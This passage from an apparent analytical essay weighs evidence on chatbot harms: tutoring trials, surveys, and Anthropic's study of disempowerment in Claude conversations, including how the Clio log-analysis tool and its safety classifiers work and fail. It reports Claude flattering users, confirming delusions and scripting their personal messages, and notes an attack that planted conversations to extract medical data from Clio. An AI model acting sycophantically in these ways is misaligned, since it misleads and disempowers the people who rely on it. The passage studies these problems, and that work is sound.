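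Rainie and Anderson asked a broader set of questions and got results much more favourable to chatbots. Among users, 42% said that AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% that it had worsened it. For decision-making the figures were 39% and 6%, and for social skills 18% and 9%. But 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated.

If even the 8% applied to ChatGPT's billion weekly users, 80 million people would think less well than before, although a survey of Americans can't establish that. The sample may also lean towards keen users. 65% of the adults in it had used a language model in the past week, whereas a Pew survey covered in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) found that 49% of adults use chatbots.

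The bigger problem is that people judge their own thinking poorly, and someone whose judgment has got worse has to use that same judgment to answer the survey. Participants in the flattery experiments preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise, so a favourable self-report is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

People are also more pessimistic about others than about themselves. Only 15% of adults in Rainie and Anderson's survey were confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, reports that more Americans say chatbots hurt people who seek social and mental health support from them than say chatbots help. That is an opinion about other people's experience, so it can't be added to a count of harms.

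### Lost practice

A correct answer can do damage too. A student who asks for the solution to an equation and gets it has been helped, but has skipped the exercise. Earlier studies have found that access to general-purpose AI can improve students' work while they have it but lower their performance when they later work without it.

Three randomised trials from 2026 seem to give conflicting results. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) tested a study assistant based on GPT-4o at the University of Maryland. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add it to their courses, and students could choose whether to use it. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested Google's chatbot in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, students in half of the classrooms used it in pairs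 during teacher-led lessons.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce them immediately or at least a term later.

| | Students | Measure of learning | Effect in standard deviations |
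|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 | Final course grade | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 | Maths test by an outside firm | +0.26 |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 | Mostly supervised exams | +0.32 by student, +0.26 by class |

A drop of 0.37 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile, while a gain of 0.26 would move them to the 60th. All three estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for Sierra Leone is 0.03 to 0.49, and the overall Maryland result isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold.

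The Maryland result has a more serious problem. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If that 15% accounted for the entire overall loss of 0.29 standard deviations, their grades must have fallen by an average of 0.29 / 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations. That would move an average student to roughly the bottom 3% of the class, which is hard to believe of a tool that many users opened only once.

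The assistant could have affected students who never opened it, for example if having an official chatbot in the course encouraged them to use other chatbots for their assignments. But with only 30 instructors, chance differences between them could also explain much of the result. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost, who co-wrote the paper, as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study."

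The two positive trials provide more convincing evidence about learning but less evidence about everyday use. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the goals and led a discussion after the students had worked with Gemini, and only 5% of conversations focused on getting direct answers. In Maryland, about 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work. Li and colleagues required tools that went beyond students' existing use of AI, and students in the comparison classes could presumably keep using ordinary chatbots. None of the three trials tested students working alone with a general-purpose chatbot on an essay due the next morning.

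Benefits, like harms, may fade. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave students AI help with maths practice and tested them again later. The gains on the delayed test were only marginally significant and came mostly from material the students had practised.

### Subtracting the benefits

Critics of the everyday-use view argue that it counts the harms of everyday use but not the benefits. A student who gets one wrong explanation from a chatbot may get ten good ones the same week, and might otherwise have had no help at all, since few students can afford a human tutor every evening. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school.

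Subtracting losses from gains makes sense when both fall on the same person and concern the same thing, such as a student's maths. It makes less sense across people, because a good student's higher score does nothing for a weak student who falls behind.

The Sierra Leone trial shows how an average can hide this. Students who started one standard deviation further ahead gained an extra 0.195 from the programme. If that relationship is linear, the gain falls to zero for students about 1.3 standard deviations below average, so roughly the weakest tenth of students gained nothing or did worse. In Maryland, the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college, though the doubts about the main result also apply to this estimate.

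Subtracting the benefits from the harms also doesn't show where the harms arise. Chatbots could do far more good than harm overall while most of the harm they do still comes from everyday use. The benefits matter when deciding whether people should use chatbots and how much usefulness a developer should give up to prevent small harms.

### Why lower grades leave no record

Suppose the Maryland figure is right and the assistant lowers grades by 0.37 standard deviations. In a course where one standard deviation is ten points, a student who would have scored 80 gets about 76. Many students who don't use the assistant also score 76, and a bad night's sleep could explain the lower grade, so neither the student nor the instructor has any reason to suspect the chatbot.

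The loss in grades did not happen on a particular day, so nobody can enter it in an incident database. A student who sued would have to prove that their own grade would have been higher. The trial can't prove that, because it shows only a lower average, and some students in the same class may have gained. Automated screening would not flag a conversation in which a student asked for an explanation and got a correct one, and about 85% of the students had no conversation with the assistant to screen.

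Only a comparison between groups can reveal such a loss, and the groups have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 / d²

This gives about 117 students per group for an effect of 0.37 and 400 for the 0.20 drop in social satisfaction. A trial that assigns whole classes needs more students, because those in the same class share a teacher and resemble each other. One person looking back on a year of chatbot use has no comparison group.

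A school's own records can even be misleading. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), a study of about 36,000 students in Israel, found that the arrival of ChatGPT raised grades by roughly 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied on take-home work. In another study, the share of A grades rose by about 13 percentage points. Both research teams think students were letting AI do the work without becoming more skilled, in which case the higher grades hid the damage, but neither team measured skill directly.

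Some of the people harmed by a chatbot may never have used it. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on a randomised trial of AI in teaching, which found that it can undermine learning and that students felt less motivated. A study of those students' own chats would not show this harm.

Everyday errors sometimes leave a record, as when a judge spots an invented citation in a court filing or a patient sues over missed medical care. In those cases, someone can point to a particular document or decision, which isn't possible when people lose practice at a skill or their friendships get slightly worse.

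The everyday-use view is hard to refute because its defenders expect almost no reports of harm. An incident database with no entries about homework fits their view, but it would look the same if chatbots did students no harm. The view therefore depends heavily on controlled trials, and the ones so far have been short. The flattery trial lasted three weeks and the learning trials measured students within a single term, but a gradual loss of skill could take years to show.

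## The view that risk follows personal topics and vulnerable users

A third view is that harm clusters in common personal topics, such as breakups, illness and family arguments, and that the risk rises when the person asking is distressed, isolated or dependent on the chatbot. These events are less routine than editing an email, but most people go through them, and some now ask a chatbot what to do.

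Risk could plausibly be higher for personal topics and vulnerable users because the chatbot's mistakes are harder to catch. Someone who asks for code can run it to see whether it works, but someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative has told the chatbot only one side of the story and has no quick way to test the answer. An isolated person also has fewer friends who might notice a mistake.

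The main evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,499,397 conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic. Anthropic's models rated the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

### What the study looked for

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. A user's deeper values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning features of a conversation that could leave the user in that state. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That creates potential for disempowerment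 even if the doctor does nothing wrong.

The study covers three forms of potential, each rated from none to severe:

- *Reality distortion potential* arises when the chatbot could give the user a false picture of the world. For example, a user suspects a neighbour of spying through the smart TV because the screen flickers, and the chatbot agrees and recommends unplugging it at once.
- *Value judgment distortion potential* arises when the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot. In one example, someone in a family row over a sister's wedding keeps asking whether they are selfish and ought to feel guilty.
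- *Action distortion potential* arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending it.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which don't count as disempowerment but might make it more likely:

- *Authority projection* means placing the chatbot above oneself, for example by calling it "Master" and asking permission to sleep.
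- *Attachment* means a strong emotional bond, as when a user treats the chatbot as a spouse and keeps track of their anniversaries.
- *Reliance and dependency* means struggling to function without the chatbot. One user asked whether to shower or eat first.
- *Vulnerability* means a state that weakens someone's judgment or support. A parent whose eight-year-old has just been diagnosed with leukaemia would count as moderately vulnerable, and a person with suicidal thoughts as severely vulnerable.

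*Actualised disempowerment* refers to signs in the conversation that the damage has happened. A user might express a false belief they adopted because of what Claude told them, or return to say they regret sending a message Claude wrote.

### How common it was

Anthropic's summary of the study gives approximate frequencies for every level.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
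| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The severe cases are rare. Severe reality distortion potential, the most common of the three severe forms, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily, as Sharma and colleagues point out.

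Moderate cases are common enough to count against the idea that trouble arises only in freak situations. The researchers found moderate or severe potential for reality distortion in 7,200 conversations, for value judgment distortion in 7,883 and for action distortion in 13,172. Depending on how much these groups overlap, they include between 13,172 and 28,255 conversations, or 0.9% to 1.9% of the total.

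Many of these conversations were about ordinary life. The most common subject of potential reality distortion was what other people think or feel, such as whether someone's choice of emoji meant love. Claude also confirmed some delusions of the kind that make the news, such as that a user was a prophet or the target of a surveillance plot. It agreed too readily with what the user already believed, or sounded certain about something nobody could know, much more often than it invented facts, which was rare. With value judgments, the usual problem was that Claude judged somebody in the user's life. With actions, it was that Claude wrote the user a complete script, most often for a personal relationship. Users generally asked for these judgments and scripts and rarely objected to them.

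The study also suggests that harm can occur without a long escalation. In most conversations with reality distortion potential, the problem grew as the conversation went on, much as it did in the chat logs of people with delusions. The other two forms usually stayed at about the same level throughout. A person who asks Claude to write one text message after another may never become more extreme, but could still send many messages they don't mean.

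Actualised reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and actualised action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). That is about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and about one in fifty of those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. The researchers found no actualised value judgment distortion.

The 0.048% and 0.018% figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't show that chatbots affect beliefs more than actions. A user's statement that they were now convinced of something false was enough to count as reality distortion. To count as action distortion, the user had to have acted because of Claude and also regretted the action or felt it wasn't really theirs. The researchers think both figures are probably lower bounds, since someone who regrets sending a message has little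 reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

### Does vulnerability raise the risk?

Disempowerment potential mostly became more common as each of the four amplifying factors became more severe. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, signs of actual disempowerment also became more common, and they were most strongly associated with authority projection and attachment. The third view predicts this pattern.

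Part of the link between the two ratings comes from their definitions, though. The rating instructions list being unable to make basic decisions without AI as a sign of severe action distortion potential, and being unable to function without AI as a sign of severe reliance. A user who asks Claude whether to get out of bed, what to wear and what to eat will tend to score highly on both, so the ratings would rise together even if reliance had no effect.

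Vulnerability overlaps less with the three forms of potential, since grief doesn't by itself make a belief false. But under the instructions, mental health crises count as "high-stakes", and higher stakes raise the severity rating. So the same flattering reply could get a higher rating for reality distortion if the user is in crisis.

A user's vulnerability is also hard to separate from the topic. People reveal a divorce or depression when they talk about their lives, but usually not when they ask for help with a spreadsheet. The study can detect vulnerability only when something in the conversation points to it, so it will have counted some vulnerable people who asked about spreadsheets as stable. A fairer test would follow the same people across topics and check whether a depressed user is also at higher risk when asking about tax.

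Most conversations with severely vulnerable users had no severe reality distortion potential. Even if every case of it had involved a severely vulnerable user, about three quarters of these conversations would still have had none.

A steep rise in risk with vulnerability also doesn't mean that most cases involve vulnerable people. Moderate or severe vulnerability appeared in 31,222 conversations (2.1% of the total). For these to make up half of all conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, between 21% and 45% of them would need to have such potential, depending on how much the three forms of disempowerment overlap. If the share is lower, most cases come from people who seemed to be coping, because there are so many more of them.

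Vulnerability doesn't seem to be necessary for harm either, since flattery also affected ordinary participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The evidence does suggest that vulnerability raises the risk.

### Rates by topic

Rates differ widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues report moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% each for health and wellness and for society and culture, and under 1% for software. The chart in Anthropic's summary shows somewhat higher rates for the three personal or social topics, with about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle, 5.6% for health and wellness, and 6.2% for society and culture. Legal and government topics come next at about 3%, followed by business and finance at 1.2%.

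Actual disempowerment followed a similar pattern at much lower rates. It appeared in about 0.65% of conversations on society and culture, 0.57% of those on relationships and lifestyle, and 0.34% of those on health and wellness. No other topic was much above 0.1%.

A newer study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), also supports this view, using a different measure. Anthropic took about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison 2026). All of these conversations were personal, so a contrast between personal conversations and coding can't explain the differences.

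These rates also depend on the model, and a topic can be risky mainly because a particular model handles it badly. In the same study, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance, after the company used what it learned to train the newer model. About 62% of the conversations in the December 2025 study were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its rates may be too high for current models.

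### Which topics supply the most cases

The number of cases from a topic is its share of conversations multiplied by its rate. Anthropic's chart puts software at about 40% of Claude conversations, education and career at 38%, and business and finance at 26%. The smaller topics, including relationships and health, each have less than about 8%, but their exact shares are unclear, so the table assumes 5% for each. It also assumes a rate of 0.5% for education and career, which the chart shows as under 1%, and 0.1% for software, which it shows as close to zero.

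| Topic | Share of conversations | Rate of moderate or severe potential | Cases per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | 5% (assumed) | 9.5% | 475 |
| Business and finance | 26% | 1.2% | 312 |
| Society and culture | 5% (assumed) | 6.2% | 310 |
| Health and wellness | 5% (assumed) | 5.6% | 280 |
| Education and career | 38% | 0.5% (assumed) | 190 |
| Legal and government | 5% (assumed) | 3% | 150 |
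| Software development | 40% | 0.1% (assumed) | 40 |

On these assumptions, relationships, society and health account for about 60% of the cases in the table, which fits the view well. But business has the second-highest number of cases, despite a rate of only 1.2%, because people talk to Claude about it so often.

The order is uncertain. If relationships, society, health and law each had 3% of conversations instead of 5%, business would come first, and the three topics with the highest rates would account for only about half of the cases. Relationships would need at least 3.3% of conversations to produce as many cases as business. The shares also add up to more than 100% because one conversation can belong to several topics. For example, a conversation about an argument with a boss might count under both relationships and career.

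So the claim that conversations on personal topics carry the highest risk per conversation has much better support than the claim that most cases arise there.

### The same rates with ChatGPT's mix of topics

Coding is much rarer on ChatGPT than on Claude, at 4.2% of messages in the 2025 usage study by Chatterji and colleagues. Even if ChatGPT behaved exactly like Claude on each topic, its different mix of topics would give it a different overall rate.

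The simplest adjustment is to reduce software's share of conversations from 40% to 4.2% and scale up the other topics in proportion, from 60% to 95.8%, or by a factor of about 1.6. If software conversations account for almost none of the cases of severe reality distortion potential, their overall rate rises from 0.076% to about 0.12%, or from 1 in 1,300 conversations to about 1 in 800.

But this adjustment assumes that conversations about relationships grow in proportion to other topics, and the ChatGPT data suggest they don't. Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Applying Claude's rate of 9.5% to that share gives about 180 cases per 100,000, well below the 475 estimated for Claude.

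Practical guidance may instead be the largest source of cases on ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT Users Want* puts it at 28.3% of requests. The category mixes health questions with tutoring, so no single rate from Claude obviously applies to it.

| ChatGPT topic | Share | Rate borrowed from Claude | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.2% | 0.1%, as assumed for software | 4 |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 9.5%, as for relationships | 180 |
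| Practical guidance, low estimate | 28.3% | 0.5%, as assumed for education | 140 |
| Practical guidance, high estimate | 28.3% | 5.6%, as for health | 1,580 |

Practical guidance would overtake relationships if its rate were just 0.64%. It would reach that rate if an eighth of it were health questions and those had Claude's rate for health.

These figures depend on several assumptions that could easily be wrong. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary substantially between companies, because the models behave differently and attract different people. The topic labels also don't match, since some conversations labeled "relationships and lifestyle" on Claude may count as practical guidance on ChatGPT.

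The two studies also use different units, with the ChatGPT shares based on messages and the Claude shares and rates based on conversations. If a conversation about a breakup has 40 messages and one about a recipe has two, the breakup accounts for 95% of the messages but half of the conversations. In that case, the 1.9% would overstate the share of conversations about relationships. The mismatch may be smaller than this example suggests, because Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* reports that the researchers sampled only one message from each conversation.

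### Harms that the definitions leave out

Critics can argue that the low rate for software partly results from the study's design. The study is about beliefs, values and actions that involve values, and most coding involves none of these. Before the detailed ratings, a smaller model removed conversations that looked purely technical or factual, as well as those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233 of the 1.5 million conversations (7.35%).

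The rating instructions exclude several kinds of damage that would count as harm under a broader definition. Incorrect code and wrong calculations do not count as reality distortion. If a student has Claude write a science paper and hands it in, the rating for action distortion is "none", even though, according to the instructions, this could undermine learning. If the paper is for an ethics class, the rating is "mild" because the topic involves values, although the student might miss out on the same practice in both cases.

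Counting the missing harms could change the ranking of topics. Software makes up 40% of Claude's traffic. If one in every 100 software conversations led to code that later deleted records or exposed customers' details, there would be 400 harms per 100,000 conversations overall. That is close to the 475 cases estimated for relationships, and those are only potential harms. The study's rate for software would still be close to zero because it leaves out these later harms.

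A study of disempowered users that excludes malicious ones also misses harm to other people. For example, a man who asks a chatbot to help him harass a former partner may lose no autonomy himself, but she can still be harmed.

The rating instructions may also raise the rates for some personal topics. They classify medical decisions as high-stakes and feedback on creative work as low-stakes. One overconfident answer about a diagnosis can therefore be rated "moderate", while similar overconfidence about a short story would usually have to form a pattern to get the same rating. This may be a sensible way to rate severity, but the difference in rates between topics then reflects how the researchers weighted the stakes as well as how Claude behaved.

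Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this narrow scope. They say they chose a form of disempowerment they could study in single conversations, and they count the loss of a skill only if it affects a person's ability to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They excluded malicious users because they think a chatbot should not empower people to do harm. They describe their results as a broad picture, not a precise measurement.

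They have another answer to the charge that they screened out the problem. They instructed the screening model to keep any uncertain cases, and to judge how the user related to the chatbot rather than the topic. If a programmer wrote that they could no longer make a decision without Claude, that conversation should therefore have stayed in the sample. The low rate for software probably means that people rarely hand over their judgment while coding.

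This is a good defence of the study, but it limits what supporters of the third view can conclude from it. The study is strong evidence that one family of harms, including false beliefs about a partner and messages that people regret sending, is more likely in personal conversations. It can't show that harm in general follows the same pattern, because it excluded much of the harm that would arise elsewhere.

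Some of the harm the study missed might come from good answers. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a LessWrong post about the study, asked how to score sound advice that slowly weakens a person's habit of deciding for themselves. The commenter thought such cases might make up most conversations. If so, the harm would be spread far more evenly across topics than the topic rates suggest, and much of it would occur in conversations that the study rated "none".

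## What automated analysis of chat logs detects and misses

The three views differ on whether chat logs show harm at all. If the worst harm arises in crises, the log may stop before the damage happens. A conversation that ended because the user died can look like one that ended because the user went to bed. If most harm comes from everyday use, there may be nothing wrong with any single conversation. Logs are most useful as evidence for the third view, because readers can see a chatbot flattering a user about a breakup or writing their messages for them. This may be one reason large log studies support that view best.

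### How Clio works

Much of this evidence comes from Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations without having people read them. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. *Sampling.* Analysts draw conversations at random. They can give every conversation the same chance, or they can sample from Claude's replies, which makes long conversations more likely to be picked.
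2. *Extraction.* A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted. It writes at most two sentences and has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
3. *Embedding.* Another model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. *Clustering.* An algorithm called k-means treats these lists as points in space and sorts them into groups. It assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle. The analysts choose *k*, which can be in the thousands.
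5. *Naming.* A larger model reads 50 summaries from inside a cluster and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a title and a short description that fit the first set but not the second.
6. *Privacy checks.* The system drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model then removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

Suppose a mother asks Claude to help her answer a lawyer's letter about custody of her son. The summary might say that the user wanted help replying to a legal letter, and the conversation might be placed in a cluster called "Help with family court correspondence". The analyst sees that title and the size of the cluster. If Claude invented a law in its reply, the summary leaves that out unless the analyst's question was about mistakes.

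In a test on 5,000 conversations, the privacy steps reduced the share of texts containing private information from about 10% of the raw conversations to 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could extract medical details from a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in the data.

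### How accurate it is

To test Clio from end to end, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, which covered 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think this is partly because Claude was evasive about such material, both when writing the conversations and when sorting them. Some of the harmful topics also overlapped.

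A manual check of 200 real conversations found 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. These omissions matter if serious harm arises in long conversations, though the summaries usually kept the more harmful requests.

These tests show that Clio is good at identifying what a conversation is about, but not that it can detect whether the conversation caused any harm, which is much harder.

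Clio has been useful for finding misuse. Anthropic used it to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but many accounts were asking for keywords on the same topic. The company also found accounts reselling access to Claude, and others that used one elaborate prompt to get sexual role-play.

Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio with Anthropic's existing safety classifiers on 500,000 conversations. A model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71.

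The disagreements included both misses and false alarms. The classifiers often missed sexual content when the user had asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. But they also flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does, and people who wanted help with their résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal details.

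"Missed" and "wrongly flagged" here mean that the classifiers' results differed from another model's score. That score tracked human judgments fairly well in the 200 hand-checked conversations, but the comparison would not reveal a kind of harm that neither system detected.

All three misuse cases involved many similar conversations, which clustering is good at finding. By contrast, a conversation in which a suicidal user gets one terrible answer may be alarming by itself but belong to no larger pattern. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding such rare events.

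### From topics to disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues adapted Clio for their study of disempowerment by adding two classifiers before the clustering. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger one, then rated the rest from none to severe on each of the seven scales. The published rates come from these ratings of individual conversations. The researchers used clustering only to describe what the flagged conversations had in common.

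To test the screen, the researchers ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The screen removed 78% of the conversations, including 12% of those that the stronger model rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If it missed a similar share in the main study, the true rates of moderate or severe potential would be about 13% higher than the published ones, a small error compared with the others.

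For the stronger model, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare.

| Difference between model and human | Ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 260 | 74% |
| One level apart | 77 | 22% |
| Two or three levels apart | 13 | 4% |

The paper's main text reports that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test because there are only four levels. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate", and would fail only on severe cases. If the four levels were equally common, it would score 75%. In ordinary traffic, about one conversation in 1,300 has severe reality distortion potential, so the same model would score about 99.9% on that scale.

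The real classifier is much better than that, since it matched the human exactly on 74% of ratings even though the researchers deliberately included extra severe cases. But a difference of one level can matter a great deal. The study's main measure of risk by topic is the share of conversations rated moderate or severe, so changing a rating from mild to moderate, or the reverse, changes the count. Mild cases are much more common than moderate ones on most scales, so a slight tendency to rate them too high would noticeably inflate it.

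The classifier for authority projection was meant to find users who placed Claude above themselves, but it also wrongly flagged many who made Claude call *them* "Master". This was the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations it rated moderate or severe.

The classifiers for actualised disempowerment had even less testing. The researchers adjusted the classifiers' instructions until the results matched their own judgment on a handful of real examples. For value judgments, they couldn't find any examples to test the classifier on, so the absence of detected cases in the main study is only weak evidence that there were none.

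### Events too rare for the sample

If a sample of 1.5 million conversations contains no case of some event, the event could still be happening every day. Suppose a share *p* of all conversations include a chatbot talking someone out of calling an ambulance. The chance that *n* random conversations contain no such case is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of finding no cases falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if researchers find none, the highest reasonably plausible rate is about 3/*n*. For 1.5 million conversations, that is two per million, or 200 cases a day for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

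That assumes the classifier would recognise every case. If it caught only half of them, the limit would double to 400 a day.

Even when researchers find cases, there may be too few to estimate a rate precisely. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers a sample of 250,000 conversations and reports that about 0.002% contained requests that broke its rules on elections. If that is a share of the whole sample, it amounts to about five conversations. With so few, the true rate could easily be anywhere from a third to twice the reported figure.

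The minimum cluster size hides much more than the sample size does. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example minimum. With that minimum and a sample of 1.5 million, a pattern would need to occur in at least one in 30,000 conversations to get its own cluster. That is over 3,300 times a day if there are 100 million conversations a day. Rarer patterns disappear or end up in a larger cluster with a vaguer name. For example, a conversation in which Claude encouraged self-harm might fall under "Provide emotional support".

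This limit affects the descriptions more than the rates, because Sharma and colleagues counted conversations before grouping them. They could report that 0.018% of conversations showed actualised action distortion without having a large cluster for each kind. But readers learn what those cases were like only from the cluster summaries, and the researchers noticed during development that the summaries weren't always accurate.

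Developers could do more than outsiders to find rare cases. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a basic Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, analysing all 100 million conversations from one day would cost about $49,000. For safety work, Anthropic also uses a version of Clio that has no minimum cluster size and can link results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff can see them. A developer may therefore know about rare cases that can't appear in its published studies.

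### What happens outside the transcript

The man who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets had a stroke weeks after the conversation. He may never have mentioned it to the chatbot, whose answer may have looked satisfactory at the time. In that case, a larger sample would not help, because no log would record the stroke.

Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to find when researchers look at conversations one at a time. The 19 people in the delusion study by Moore and colleagues averaged about 250 conversations each. A random sample might include only one of a person's conversations, perhaps a short one with an odd question about physics. Similarly, a year of homework help for one student would look like unrelated requests from different students.

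Sharma and colleagues studied single transcripts for privacy reasons, and they recommend that future studies interview users and follow them across several conversations.

Logs can also make conversations look more harmful than they were. A user may ask Claude to write an angry message to their sister, feel better and never send it. Someone who seems to believe a conspiracy theory may be testing the chatbot or writing a story without saying so. The classifier was instructed to ignore fiction when rating reality distortion, but it could do so only if it recognised the fiction.

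The results that Tamkin and colleagues published cover only individual users on Anthropic's free and Pro plans. They leave out business accounts and the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. A person who confides in a companion app or gets help from a school's tutoring program could therefore be using Claude without appearing in the data.

Sharma and colleagues also used only consumer conversations, all from one week in December. Their description of the sample doesn't mention excluding deleted chats or people who had opted out of training. OpenAI's Signals data excludes deleted accounts and people who opted out, so the two companies' figures cover different kinds of users as well as different chatbots.

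### Conversations that users rated

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three forms.

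The results for actual disempowerment were more mixed. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave more positive ratings than average. Those who had acted against their values gave far fewer, which is unsurprising because the classifier used regret as one of the signs. A developer who relied on complaints to find harm would therefore probably miss people who still believed what the chatbot had told them.

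The higher ratings don't show that users in general prefer conversations with disempowerment potential, because only some users leave ratings. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations with disempowerment potential and 1,000 without, and users like 70% of each. If 2% of both happy and unhappy users rate the conversations without disempowerment potential, those get 14 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down, or 70% positive. If warm, flattering replies make happy users twice as likely to rate the conversations with disempowerment potential, those get 28 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down, or 82% positive.

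Chat logs also don't record how the same person would have rated a less flattering reply. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to different replies, so their experiments are better evidence on this point.

Developers have often trained models on human ratings, so a preference for flattery could make later models worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the reply the preference model scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. The preference model therefore didn't favor such replies the way users seemed to, but it didn't reduce them either.

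The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, including a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Vulnerability rose the most of the four amplifying factors, and moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs reached about 1% in August, then partly fell back.

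The evidence that Claude was becoming more harmful is mixed. The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, and it also occurred within the highest-risk topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of it. But the increase was gradual, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared at once.

A change in who leaves ratings could produce the same trend. Suppose 1,000 out of 20,000 rated conversations in a month have disempowerment potential, or 5%. The next model writes better code, so 10,000 programmers who used to click thumbs down stop leaving ratings. The same 1,000 conversations now make up 10% of the total. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and programming did become a smaller share of the rated conversations. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems.

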